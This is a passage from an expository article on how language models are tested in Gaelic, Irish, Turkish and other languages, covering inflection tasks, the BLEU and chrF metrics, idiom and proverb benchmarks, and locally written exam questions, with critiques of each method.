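| Qwen3 32B | 87.2% | 77.4% | 35.0% |
| Llama-Krikri 8B | 85.0% | 81.6% | 30.2% |

Sophea-Genesis-1 and Gemma 4 are one point apart on reading and 31 points apart on writing inflected forms. Perros and colleagues work for the company that made Sophea-Genesis-1, so its first place deserves some caution. They started from Qwen3.6 27B and gave it extra training, some of it on inflection, keeping the test's words out of the inflection exercises. After this training, the model's score for writing inflected forms rose by 21 points, but its score on Belebele, the reading test, rose by only 1.5.

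The figures for choosing a form are less reliable. Gemma 4 wrote 68.5% of the individual forms correctly but picked the right one from a list only 64.0% of the time, although choosing should be easier. The program compared the options' probabilities, adjusted for length, without the chat format that Gemma normally uses, which may have lowered its score. There is also no human baseline. Still, all five models read translated Greek well, and their reading scores are a poor guide to how well they inflect it.

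### BLEU and chrF

Translation tasks seem to test inflection better, because a model that translates into Gaelic has to produce mutations and case forms itself. The difficulty is in the scoring, which usually relies on BLEU or chrF.

BLEU counts shared sequences of words. For each length *n* from one to four words, let p<sub>n</sub> be the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated sequence counts no more often than it occurs there. Then

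BLEU = 100 · BP · (p<sub>1</sub> · p<sub>2</sub> · p<sub>3</sub> · p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

BP is a penalty for short output. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e<sup>1 − r/c</sup>, where *r* is the length of the reference in words and *c* is the length of the output in words.

chrF counts shared sequences of characters, normally from one to six characters long and ignoring spaces. Let P be the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, averaged over the six lengths, and R the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output, averaged in the same way. Then

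chrF = 100 · (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

β is usually 2, which gives more weight to R, so leaving something out costs more than adding something.

Suppose the reference is *Chunnaic Màiri an fhuil*, "Mary saw the blood". One model writes *Chunnaic Màiri am fuil*, which has the right meaning but the wrong article and no mutation. Another writes *Chunnaic Iain an fhuil*, which is correct Gaelic for "Iain saw the blood". Both have four words, the same as the reference, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1.

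| | *Chunnaic Màiri am fuil* (wrong grammar) | *Chunnaic Iain an fhuil* (wrong person) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Two-word sequences | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Three-word sequences | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Four-word sequences | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU with smoothing | 32 | 35 |
| P and R for chrF | 0.757 and 0.714 | 0.600 and 0.566 |
| chrF | 72 | 57 |

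Plain BLEU is 0 for both translations, because one zero among the four shares makes the product zero. That rarely happens with a long text, where some four-word sequence nearly always matches. For short texts, programs use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small values. The common method counts the first zero as half a match and the next as a quarter of a match, so the last two shares both become 1/4. The first translation then gets (1/2 · 1/3 · 1/4 · 1/4)<sup>1/4</sup> = 0.32.

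The chrF figures come from the same kind of counting. Without spaces, the reference contains 18 three-character sequences and the ungrammatical translation contains 17. Thirteen sequences match, so sequences of this length contribute 13/17 to P and 13/18 to R.

BLEU scores the translation with the wrong person slightly higher, since it has only one wrong word. chrF scores the one with the wrong grammar much higher, since *am fuil* shares most of its letters with *an fhuil*. The scores alone don't show which translation has the wrong grammar and which has the wrong person. BLEU can also give a grammatical slip and a change of meaning the same score. *Chunnaic Màiri an fuil*, where only the mutation is missing, and *Chunnaic Màiri an cù*, "Mary saw the dog", both get 59 with smoothing, because each has a single wrong word at the end. chrF would separate those two, but it works poorly where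 a mutation carries the meaning. For example, writing *a cat* for *a chat* turns "his cat" into "her cat" by dropping one letter.

Both measures also penalize a correct translation that happens to use other words than the reference.

### Translating a Gaelic podcast

GaelEval includes a translation task that suits Gaelic better than FLORES-200, whose sentences come from English web articles. Devine and colleagues took the text from *An Litir Bheag* ("The Little Letter"), a podcast for learners by a fluent Gaelic speaker. The podcast has public transcripts in Gaelic and English, and its topics include folklore, place names, history and nature.

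They began with 918 pairs of transcripts and found that the publisher had swapped the Gaelic and English labels in some pairs, which they caught with a language identification program. In other pairs, the two texts didn't belong together. To find these, they had GPT-5.2 translate every Gaelic transcript into English and computed BLEU against the English transcript it was paired with. They then checked the pairs, starting with the lowest scores, and removed ten, leaving 908. BLEU works well for this because a translation of the wrong episode scores low whatever its grammar.

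Nineteen models then translated the transcripts in both directions. These are some of the results, published in April 2026:

| Model | Into Gaelic: BLEU | Into Gaelic: chrF | Into English: BLEU | Into English: chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 71.5 | 79.1 | 71.8 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 65.6 | 78.6 | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5 | 56.9 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 75.8 |
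| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.9 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.4 | 59.3 | 72.3 | 73.9 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 37.8 | 54.7 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 53.4 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros reflect formatting failures rather than the quality of the Gaelic. Devine and colleagues required each answer in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. GLM 4.7 never produced a correctly formatted reply, and GPT OSS 20B failed in the same way when it had to write Gaelic. A chrF of exactly zero also points to a formatting failure, because almost any Gaelic sentence, however bad, shares some letters with the reference. Devine and colleagues suggest that long passages in a low-resource language may disrupt a model's ability to follow a format, but they would need to run the same task in a language such as French to know whether Gaelic was the cause.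 If other models sometimes failed in this way, their scores would also be too low, by an unknown amount.

All 17 models with scores in both directions had a lower BLEU into Gaelic than into English, with averages of 51 and 69. The gap was 0.3 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 1.2 for GPT-4.1 and 35 for GPT-4o Mini. BLEU isn't on the same scale in two languages, since English has fewer word forms to get wrong, so part of the 18-point average gap may come from the measure. Comparing models within one direction avoids that problem. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were level into English, at 73.5 and 73.4, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview was almost 23 points ahead into Gaelic. Llama could evidently read Gaelic well enough to translate it but was much worse at writing it.

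The absolute scores need careful interpretation, because a BLEU above 70 is very high for whole passages, where two good translators would often choose different words. Some models may have learned from the transcripts, which are on the open web, and Devine and colleagues describe no check for this in the translation task.

They also point out that chrF is consistently higher than BLEU, particularly for translation into Gaelic, and attribute this to inflection. A model may find the right lemma but miss the form that BLEU requires, as could happen in the example with *am fuil*. But chrF is also higher than BLEU for translation into English, which has little inflection, for every model with a score above zero. The average difference is 5 points into English and 14 into Gaelic. Weaker translation into Gaelic could account for some of the extra 9 points, because BLEU requires whole sequences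 of words to match, so it falls faster than chrF as mistakes accumulate.

Two models with similar BLEU scores give a fairer comparison. GPT-5 scored 56.9 translating into Gaelic and GPT OSS 120B scored 56.2 translating into English, but chrF was 13 points higher than BLEU for Gaelic and only 7 points higher for English. Something about Gaelic therefore produces more near misses. Inflection is a plausible cause, but so are missing accents and spelling variants, which also leave most of a word's letters intact. Settling this would require counting how many words in a sample of the errors had the right lemma in the wrong form. Devine and colleagues give no such count, so their explanation is unconfirmed.

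### Building words from suffixes

If general tests and translation scores mostly miss inflection, a model could do well on them and still be poor at word forms. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to look for this in Turkish and Finnish, unrelated languages that both build long words out of suffixes.

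In the building task, the model gets a root and suffixes in scrambled order and has to join them into a word. Given *sev* ("like") with *-i*, *-diğ* and *-in*, it should answer *sevdiğini*. In the judging task, it sees a finished word and decides whether it is grammatical. The ungrammatical words have the same suffixes in another order, chosen to look as much like the correct word as possible. The Turkish set has 1,049 words with one to seven suffixes, drawn from essays by university students. Each word also has a version with an invented root, so that a model can't just remember the answer. The instructions define the invented root by giving the real one.

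On the building task, GPT-4 was the only model that did much better than joining the suffixes at random. Gemini 1.5, Aya-23 and Qwen-2.5 barely managed it. Two native speakers of each language also did a sample of the items, and GPT-4 was far behind them:

| GPT-4's shortfall from native speakers | Real roots | Invented roots |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish, building the word | 43 points | 51 points |
| Finnish, building the word | 41 points | 49 points |
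| Turkish, judging every version of a word correctly | 19 points | 47 points |
| Finnish, judging every version of a word correctly | 9 points | 25 points |

GPT-4's accuracy at building Turkish words fell almost to zero for the longest words, while length made no difference to Turkish speakers. Seven suffixes can be arranged in 5,040 orders, so guessing is unlikely to produce the right one.

Ismayilzada and colleagues ruled out some explanations for the models' poor scores. GPT-4 reads text in chunks that often cut across Turkish suffixes, but it did no better when they gave it words already split into those chunks. Putting the suffixes in the right order beforehand raised scores for building words by up to 20 points, so the models understood the task, and ordering was part of the difficulty. Giving the models a whole sentence with a blank for the word helped somewhat with building words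 but made them worse at judging words.

In their analysis of GPT-4's mistakes, only 31% of its wrong answers with real roots were ungrammatical words. Most of the others were grammatical Turkish words that didn't follow the instructions, and 67% of all the wrong answers contained a suffix that wasn't on the list. GPT-4 often seems to have written a familiar word with that root instead of assembling the one requested, which is more a failure to follow the task than a failure of grammar. With invented roots, which have no familiar words, 79% of its wrong answers were ungrammatical. This is better evidence that it hadn't mastered the suffix system.

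GPT-4 and the other three models are now several generations old. Newer studies of word formation use different languages and tasks, and their results are mixed:

- Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented words in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. If a "sottle" appears in the garden and then another one, there are two *sottles*. The models were about as accurate as the people. They did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek, an order that follows the number of speakers more closely than the complexity of the grammar. Forming a plural is a much easier task than ordering seven suffixes.
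- In Arabic, *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) found that GPT-4 could form words from invented roots about as well as from real ones. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, fell from 66.9% on real roots to 20.0% on invented ones.
- In Greek, MORFES found the same weakness in newer open-weight models, including two built specially for Greek.

The amount of text a model was trained on probably explains much of this. GPT-4's success in Arabic suggests that its Turkish results don't carry over to every morphologically rich language. None of these three studies repeats the Turkish and Finnish tasks with newer models, and models have improved quickly since 2024. On GaelEval's grammar questions, for example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored above the average of fluent speakers.

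Tests of inflection are easy to find in principle. UniMorph, a database of inflected forms, covers 182 languages, and researchers have used it for years in competitions between programs that generate word forms. But as *YallaMorph* (2026), a new test of Arabic word forms, points out, the competitions weren't designed for large language models, and UniMorph's Arabic tables are incomplete. Saeed, Vehvilainen and colleagues generated their own inflection test in *IMPACT*, and Devine and colleagues wrote theirs, because it is still unclear how much grammar models have learned, even though the models produce fluent text in many languages and improve steadily on multilingual benchmarks.

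## Idioms, set phrases and everyday replies

Someone who knows the rules of Gaelic mutation can apply them to an unfamiliar noun, but they have to learn idioms one at a time, because an idiom's meaning doesn't follow from its words. In Irish, a ladybird is *bóín Dé* ("God's little cow"), a water lily is *duilleog bháite* ("drowned leaf"), and a wolf is *mac tíre* ("son of the land"). Speakers also learn greetings, proverbs and the usual way to answer a question one at a time.

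### What translation loses

Translating a list of English idioms into Turkish doesn't produce a list of Turkish idioms. In *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding*, Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues (2026) had 89 language experts look for equivalents of English idioms in 34 languages, including Turkish but not Irish or Gaelic. For "bad apple" Turkish has *çürük elma*, "rotten apple". For "bear market" it has only a description, *düşen piyasa*, "declining market", which anyone who knows the two words can understand. "Black market" had a counterpart in 90% of the languages. The idioms left after translation are therefore often ones that many languages share, and a model might understand those from English alone.

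A list of idioms translated from English never includes one that only Turkish or Irish speakers use. *Bóín Dé*, the Irish name for a ladybird, can still appear in a translated test if an English biology question mentions ladybirds and the translator knows the Irish name. But nobody chose the question because that name is hard, and the rest of the question may well show that it refers to an insect.

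A translated test can penalize the idiomatic answer. Gaelic speakers call grass *gorm*, "blue". If an English question about the colour of grass has the options blue, yellow and green, the translator will write *gorm*, *buidhe* and *uaine* and keep *uaine* as the correct answer, so a Gaelic speaker who picks *gorm* loses the point.

The words "yes" and "no" cause trouble more often, because Gaelic and Irish have no equivalent for them. Speakers repeat the verb instead. The Gaelic question *Am faca tu Màiri?*, "Did you see Mary?", gets the answer *Chunnaic*, "saw", or *Chan fhaca*, "didn't see". The verb is irregular, so a speaker has to know both forms. Tag questions, like the English "didn't you?", also depend on the verb: after *Chunnaic thu Màiri*, "You saw Mary", the tag is *nach fhaca?* An English quiz can offer "yes" and "no" under every question, but in Gaelic the options would have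 to change with the verb.

### Gaelic questions and set phrases

A Gaelic expert wrote GaelEval's gap-fill questions from scratch, including ten items on questions and tags and ten on formulaic expressions. Devine and colleagues found the models' clearest weakness in these two categories. On questions and tags, fluent speakers averaged 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 50% and GPT-5 scored 30%. On formulaic expressions, the speakers averaged 82% and the best models scored roughly 40% to 60%. These results come from the version with English instructions, published in April 2026.

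Neither model was weak overall. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 96 of the 120 items right. On the 110 items outside questions and tags, it scored 83% and GPT-5 scored 75%. Gemini got about 80% on relative clauses ("the man who came"), while the speakers got only 53%. Devine and colleagues think that models may handle the codified grammar of Gaelic more reliably than its everyday exchanges, which would matter to anyone who uses a chatbot to practise conversation.

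The evidence is thin, however, because each of the two categories has only ten items, so one question is worth ten points, and relative clauses have only five items. A model that answers 80% of such questions correctly on average would still get five or fewer out of ten about once in thirty tries, and Devine and colleagues compared 16 categories, so one low score may be bad luck. GPT-5's three out of ten is harder to explain as bad luck, since a model with its overall accuracy would score that low less than once in a hundred tries. Several strong models also fell short on the same two categories, which is some evidence of a real weakness. But they all answered the same 20 questions, which may be unusually hard for models, and outsiders can't check because the questions are unpublished. Devine and colleagues call the differences indicative and want a larger test with equal numbers of items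 in each category.

### Translating Irish phrases

A small study of Irish, *Gaeilge Bhriste ó Shamhlacha Cliste* ("Broken Irish from Clever Models"; Clifford, Walsh and colleagues, Celtic Language Technology Workshop, 2025), found a similar weakness in older systems. The researchers wrote 189 words and sentences to cover ten features of Irish that are hard to translate. These included idiomatic names such as *bóín Dé* and *mac tíre*, phrases with "yes" and "no", place names, mythical creatures, swear words, words with several meanings, and the vocative, the case for addressing someone. To call a man named *Seán*, an Irish speaker says *a Sheáin*, which changes both the beginning and the end of the name.

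They entered each example by hand into Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing Translator, the European Commission's eTranslation and ChatGPT 3.5, and also gave 132 of them to Llama 2. Some examples were in English and some in Irish. A fluent speaker then marked each translation. "High-quality" meant correct, grammatical and right for the context. "Plausible" also included translations that would be right in some other context, such as a word-for-word version of an idiom.

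| System | Plausible | High-quality |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 51.3% | 36.5% |
| Google | 47.6% | 38.1% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 46% | 38.1% |
| eTranslation | 45% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 | 28% | 16% |

The gap between the shares of plausible and high-quality translations was widest for idiomatic phrases, animal names and mythical creatures. Clifford and colleagues think that these phrases were rare or absent in the systems' training data, so the systems translated them word for word. Only 14% of vocative translations were plausible, but all of those were high-quality, because a form like *a Sheáin* is either right or wrong. For sentences with "I am", for which Irish has two verbs, 60% of translations were plausible, and all of those were also high-quality.

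These figures are a poor guide to current models, since ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 were already old when the study appeared. The study also included no easy sentences for comparison, so it can't show how much of the failure came from the idioms and how much from weak Irish in general. The researcher who wrote the examples also marked the answers alone, although a speaker of another dialect might have accepted other translations. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to add plain sentences to a future test.

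### Four ways to test a phrase

Test makers mostly use one of four tasks. The table shows an example of each using *bóín Dé*. The Irish sentence in the third row is from Clifford and colleagues, and the other items are invented.

| Task | Example | How a model could pass without mastering the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the meaning | "What is *bóín Dé*?" Options: ladybird, thunderstorm, gravestone, porridge | It knows that *bóín* is an animal and picks the only living thing |
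| Complete the phrase | *Bóín* ___ | It remembers that *Dé* often comes next but not what the phrase means |
| Translate it in context | *Is feithid é bóín Dé*, "A ladybird is an insect" | It guesses a common insect from *feithid*, "insect" |
| Use it in a reply | A child asks in Irish about a red beetle with black spots | It writes "a small red insect" in Irish |

### Choosing the meaning

The quality of a multiple-choice test of meaning depends on its wrong options. *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (2026) acknowledges that its test used randomly drawn wrong meanings, so models may have found the right one by elimination.

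Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, built a more careful test for Quebec French. They collected 4,633 Quebec expressions, mostly from dictionaries. One is *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, "tie your woolly hat on with wire", which means "brace yourself". Each expression had ten possible definitions, so random guessing would score 10%. A language model wrote the nine false ones, a program rejected any that were too close to the true one, and the researchers checked the rest. Of 111 models, 66% did significantly worse on these expressions than on a matching set from standard French, and 9% did better. Beauchemin and colleagues argue that a model can infer much of a dialect's grammar from the standard language but has to have met its idioms. By the same reasoning, a test of Gaelic idioms would be a good way to find out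 whether a model knows Gaelic or is relying on Gaelic's similarity to Irish.

Azime, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *ProverbEval*, built a test for four Ethiopian languages and English that includes three of these ways of testing or close relatives of them. Volunteers gathered proverbs from books, websites and their own memory, and wrote an explanation of each. A model had to choose the right explanation from four, fill a blank in a proverb, or produce the proverb that fitted an explanation. For the last task they relied mainly on chrF. These are GPT-4o's results when the explanations were in the language of the proverb (for Ge'ez, an old language that nobody now speaks natively, they were in Amharic):

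| Language | Proverbs | Chose the right explanation | Produced the proverb (chrF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 437 | 87.0% | 50.4 |
| Afaan Oromo | 502 | 78.8% | 16.9 |
| Amharic | 483 | 59.5% | 5.6 |
| Ge'ez | 434 | 51.9% | 6.0 |
| Tigrinya | 380 | 43.3% | 6.4 |

GPT-4o could often recognise what an Oromo proverb meant but could hardly ever supply one. The chrF scores somewhat exaggerate the differences between languages, because Afaan Oromo uses the Latin alphabet and the other three use the Ethiopic script. An Ethiopic character stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so one wrong vowel makes the whole character wrong. A different proverb with the right meaning would also score close to zero.

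The accuracy figures also vary with the test setup. Choosing among English explanations of Amharic proverbs, Llama 3 8B scored 73.9% when the right answer always came first, 9.9% when it always came last and 27.0% when the order was random, because it mostly chose the first option. Option order affected GPT-4o less, but its Amharic score averaged 59.5% over three random orders and only 40.2% in another set of runs over three wordings of the instructions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would do better, but test makers still have to shuffle the options and try several prompts.

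Many proverbs also make sense when translated, which makes them weaker test items. One Amharic proverb literally means that the son resembles his father and the cheese its milk. A model with no knowledge of Amharic proverbs could match that to "children turn out like their parents". Azime and colleagues tried to measure this effect by machine-translating the proverbs into English first, and on average it made little difference. GPT-4o's score in Amharic rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, but that gain is no bigger than the difference between its two earlier scores on the untranslated proverbs. *Bóín Dé* is a better test item because its literal translation, "God's little cow", gives little hint of its meaning.

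The Turkish CETVEL suite contains 1,730 proverbs with dictionary definitions, and Er and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B matched 92.5% of them correctly in 2025. It got 72.6% on 442 riddles. The next best model on the proverbs, Aya Expanse 32B, scored 82.4% on them but only 41.2% on the riddles. Some of the low scores seem to come from faults in the method. Kanarya 2B and a Trendyol model, both made for Turkish, scored 0.0% on the proverbs, although random guessing would have got hundreds right. CETVEL scores models by the probability they assign to each option, and these two evidently assigned higher probabilities to the wrong definitions, perhaps because of their length or style. The researchers also used Llama 3.3 70B, the top scorer, to pick the wrong definitions, which could have made the test easier or harder for that model than for the others.

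Idioms are harder for models to interpret in a sentence than alone. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers collect 2,278 idioms in 18 languages, 12 of them low-resource. Most can also be meant literally. In the 12 low-resource languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right figurative meaning 92.5% of the time when given the idiom alone. In context, it got 94.8% of the figurative uses right but only 52.9% of the literal ones. GPT-5.2 got 86.7% and 58.9% right, respectively. Both models did about nine points better when the idiom was part of a short dialogue instead of a single sentence.

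Models tend to give a phrase's idiomatic meaning whatever the context. But the question was always "What does the phrase mean?", and a person might also give the idiomatic meaning after reading about a real bucket. The wording of the question may therefore explain some of the errors on phrases used literally.

### Completing the phrase

Completion tests are easy to build because they need no wrong options. *NorEval* (2025), a suite of Norwegian tests, includes about 3,500 idioms with the last word missing. After *bite på*, "bite on", the model should add *kroken*, "the hook", or *agnet*, "the bait". GPT-SW3, a fairly small model made for Swedish and neighbouring languages, scored best. Models with extra training to follow instructions did no better than chance. But in a check of 25 of their answers, only one was simply the wrong ending. Ten were in the wrong language, usually English, Swedish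 or Danish, and in seven the model had misunderstood the task. Most of the others contained extra text or copied the question. So a low score on a completion test doesn't necessarily mean that a model hasn't learned the idioms.

A model can also pass a test of set phrases without understanding them. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 100 common Italian proverbs. The models had to complete each proverb, choose its ending from a list, or choose from a list where every ending was wrong and the correct answer was "none of the other answers".

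| Model | Completed the proverb | Chose the true ending | Noticed it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 92% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 93% | 94% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88% | 75% | 6% |

The proverb *A buon intenditor, poche parole* means "To a wise man, few words". The false endings included *foche canore*, "singing seals", which sounds similar, and *zero chiacchiere*, "zero chatter", which means nearly the same. Most models mainly chose wrong endings that were close in meaning. Mensa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised patterns more than on understanding. However, a model that picks "zero chatter" has plainly grasped the meaning. It has missed the instruction to complete the proverb exactly, so the last column measures attention to wording as much as knowledge of proverbs.

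Tests that ask a model to complete an idiom can also be lenient about grammar. Mensa and colleagues accepted any ending that was about 80% or more similar to the true one, so a long ending with one wrong letter would pass. In Irish or Gaelic, that letter could be the one that marks a mutation.

### Using the phrase in a reply

Having a model reply in the language comes closest to what speakers do, but these replies are the hardest to score, and the model can avoid any idiom it doesn't know by using plainer words. A test writer can prevent this by choosing exchanges with no plainer alternative. For example, the short reply to the Gaelic question *Am faca tu Màiri?* ("Did you see Màiri?") has to be *Chunnaic* ("saw") or *Chan fhaca* ("didn't see"). A model might instead use *Tha* ("is") to mean "yes", but that answers a different question.

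## Local knowledge: translated questions, national exams and questions generated from Gaelic texts

People learn many facts along with their first language. Turkish pupils learn what the new republic had to settle with its neighbours in the 1920s, and Gaelic speakers hear stories about particular hills and lochs. A translated benchmark instead tests the facts that the writers of the English test chose to ask about, so the Turkish version of MMLU includes a question about who votes in American elections.

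### Sorting MMLU by culture

Singh and colleagues, who made Global MMLU, measured how common such questions are. They drew 50 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and 200 annotators read them in English. For each question, the annotators recorded whether a person would need knowledge of a culture, a place or a dialect to answer it. Questions that needed any of these went into a "culturally sensitive" group, and the rest into a "culturally agnostic" group. The question about American voters is sensitive because it requires geographical knowledge. Another, about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, requires knowledge of dialect because the phrase is an American term for a small family firm.

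The sensitive group made up 28% of the sample, or about 800 questions. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were Western, and nearly three quarters of those were for the United States. Middle Eastern culture accounted for 2.7%. The paper's introduction describes the whole 28% as Western, a slight overstatement, since about one culture tag in seven was not. Among the geographical tags, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. In the humanities, 68% of questions were sensitive, compared with only 30 of the 950 in science, technology and mathematics.

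Sorting the questions lets researchers report two scores, as Singh and colleagues recommend. But they acknowledge that they added no questions about other cultures. Dropping the sensitive questions from the Turkish version would remove most of the American content and leave a test with hardly anything about Turkey.

They then tested 14 models from 2024, which on average scored higher on the sensitive questions. The large open-weight models averaged 66.8% on these and 61.6% on the agnostic ones. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the subjects the questions covered, because models did well in the humanities and social sciences and worse in medicine and science. When they balanced the test, with 200 questions of each kind, the sensitive ones became the harder group. Models trained mostly on English text have been trained on a lot of material about American politics. A Turkish student may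 not have read much about it, and could do worse than a model for reasons that have nothing to do with Turkish.

### How far the rankings move

Singh and colleagues also ranked the 14 models in each language on the whole annotated sample and on each group. Rankings on the agnostic questions differed from those on the whole sample by an average of 3.7 positions, and rankings on the sensitive questions differed by 7.3.

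These changes are smaller than they sound, because the figures appear to be totals for all 14 models in a language, judging by the published table of every model's moves in 16 languages. No model in that table moved more than three places. On average, a model moved about half a place on the sensitive questions and a quarter of a place on the agnostic ones. Chinese had some of the largest changes, where Qwen2.5 7B fell three places, Command R+ rose two, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places. Outside that table, the largest single move was five places, in Malagasy.

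Part of the difference between 3.7 and 7.3 would appear even if culture had no effect. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample used as the yardstick, so a ranking based on them has to resemble the ranking on the whole sample. The sensitive group is much smaller, so chance affects its ranking more. A fairer comparison would set the sensitive questions against a random 28% of the sample. The split is therefore decent evidence that MMLU leans towards the United States, but weak evidence that this changes which model looks best.

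### Questions written in Turkish

Testing what a model knows about Turkey requires questions written for Turks, and the easiest source of thousands of them is the school system. *TurkishMMLU* (Yüksel, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses 10,032 multiple-choice questions from an online platform where the education ministry helps pupils prepare for the university entrance exam. Curriculum experts wrote the questions, which have five options each and cover nine subjects, from mathematics to religion and ethics. Yüksel and colleagues left out questions with pictures and checked random batches of 30 for formatting errors, correcting their software until several batches in a row had none.

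One history question, which an English test would be unlikely to include, asks which issue Turkish foreign policy did *not* have to deal with after 1923. The options are the Turkish straits, the capitulations (old trade and legal privileges for foreigners), foreign debts, the border with Iraq, and the population exchange. The answer is the capitulations, which the Treaty of Lausanne abolished in 1923. Yüksel and colleagues show four models' answers to the question, and only GPT-4o's was correct.

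The platform also records the share of users who answered each question correctly (40% for that one), a rough measure of difficulty that few benchmarks have. The middle 40% of questions had success rates between 28% and 41%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. But the users were pupils practising online, and some may have clicked through without thinking, so these figures are a poor substitute for a human baseline.

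Several other groups have since built Turkish tests:

- In *Setting standards in Turkish NLP*, Bayram, Fincan and colleagues present TR-MMLU, with 6,200 questions in 62 categories. It goes beyond the school subjects of TurkishMMLU to fields such as law and healthcare.
- Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues (2025), in *TUMLU*, assembled 38,139 questions in eight Turkic languages from public books and websites. Most are official or sample questions for university entrance exams. The Turkish part is TurkishMMLU with one wrong option removed from each question, which raises the guessing score from 20% to 25%.
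- CETVEL, by Er and colleagues, combines 23 tasks, nearly all from existing datasets. They include 900 questions from TurkishMMLU, the proverbs and riddles, and questions about Turkish and Islamic history. Others, such as Belebele and XNLI, are translations, so an overall CETVEL score mixes translated and native material.
- Toraman, Sever and colleagues (2026), in *TurkBench*, collected new data instead of reusing old sets. Its 8,151 items fall into 21 subtasks under six headings: knowledge, language understanding, reasoning, content moderation, grammar and vocabulary, and following instructions. Developers can submit their models to it online.

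Several people have usually worked on exam questions from an official source, so questions from elsewhere need more checking. Volunteer students and teachers wrote the Azerbaijani questions in TUMLU, and native speakers found that about 10% of a sample were invalid or had the wrong answer marked as correct. For their experiments, Isbarov and colleagues used a smaller set with up to 100 hand-checked questions per subject.

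### What models score, and what stays hard

In 2024 GPT-4o led TurkishMMLU with 83.1%, and the best open-weight model, Llama 3 70B, scored 67.3%. Each model first saw five solved questions. When those examples contained full worked solutions instead of bare answers, GPT-4o rose to 88.2%:

| Subject group | GPT-4o, examples with answers only | GPT-4o, examples with worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
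| Mathematics | 59.0% | 84.0% |
| Natural sciences | 75.3% | 86.3% |
| Turkish language and literature | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 95.3% | 92.5% |

The group that includes Turkish history was the easiest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the same pattern on the Turkish part of TUMLU, scoring 91% in history and 94% in geography, but 77% in mathematics and 76% in language and literature. So even in 2024, the best models had little difficulty with school-level facts about Turkey. Turkish has a large Wikipedia and many online newspapers, and facts that every pupil has to learn probably appear in them many times.

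Step-by-step reasoning added 25 points to GPT-4o's mathematics score but nothing to its language and literature score. This would make sense if the literature questions depend on having read particular texts or knowing a point of grammar, which reasoning cannot supply. But each subject had only 100 questions, and on TUMLU the same method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's language and literature score from 76% to 87%.

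Language and literature was usually Claude's weakest subject in the other Turkic languages, with scores of 55% in Uzbek and 42% in Karakalpak. *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, 2026) also found this weakness in Kyrgyz, using 7,977 native questions from the national test for university applicants. The 26 models tested were less accurate and less consistent on Kyrgyz language and literature than on mathematics or physics. The researchers think the models have probably learned too little that is specific to Kyrgyz, but they don't claim to have shown it.

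GPT-4o also did worse on the questions that pupils found hard. With worked examples, it correctly answered 96.1% of roughly the easiest third and 80.1% of the hardest. It still did far better than the pupils, whose success rate on each of those hard questions was at most 28%.

The most recent scores in CETVEL are for GPT-5, which averaged 81.9% on the multiple-choice tasks, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4.1 and 80.8% for GPT-4o. With 100 questions per task, these differences are too small to mean much. Stronger models have appeared since. The results also depend heavily on how the program collects an answer. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 60.1% on multiple choice when the program compared the probabilities of the options, and 78.9% in the comparison with the GPT models, which wrote out their answers. The small sample can't explain most of that 19-point difference. An open-weight model's score on a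 Turkish test can therefore be compared with a commercial model's only if both took the test in the same way.

Some of CETVEL's lowest scores come from three tasks that are specific to Turkish, and in each case the scoring method matters as well:

- For the history questions, the model gets a passage and has to copy out the answer. Cere-Llama-3 8B, which has extra training in Turkish, got 49.2% and Llama 3.3 70B only 17.4%. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a tiny model, got 34.3%, so it is hard to believe that the task measures knowledge of Turkish history. The passage contains the answer anyway. The program accepts only an exact match, so a model that wrote *Ankara'da*, "in Ankara", where the key had *Ankara*, would get no credit.
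- Another task tests words that differ only in a circumflex accent, such as *hala*, "aunt", and *hâlâ*, "still". The best score was 67.1%. If every question has two options, like the published sample, that corresponds to knowing about a third of the answers.
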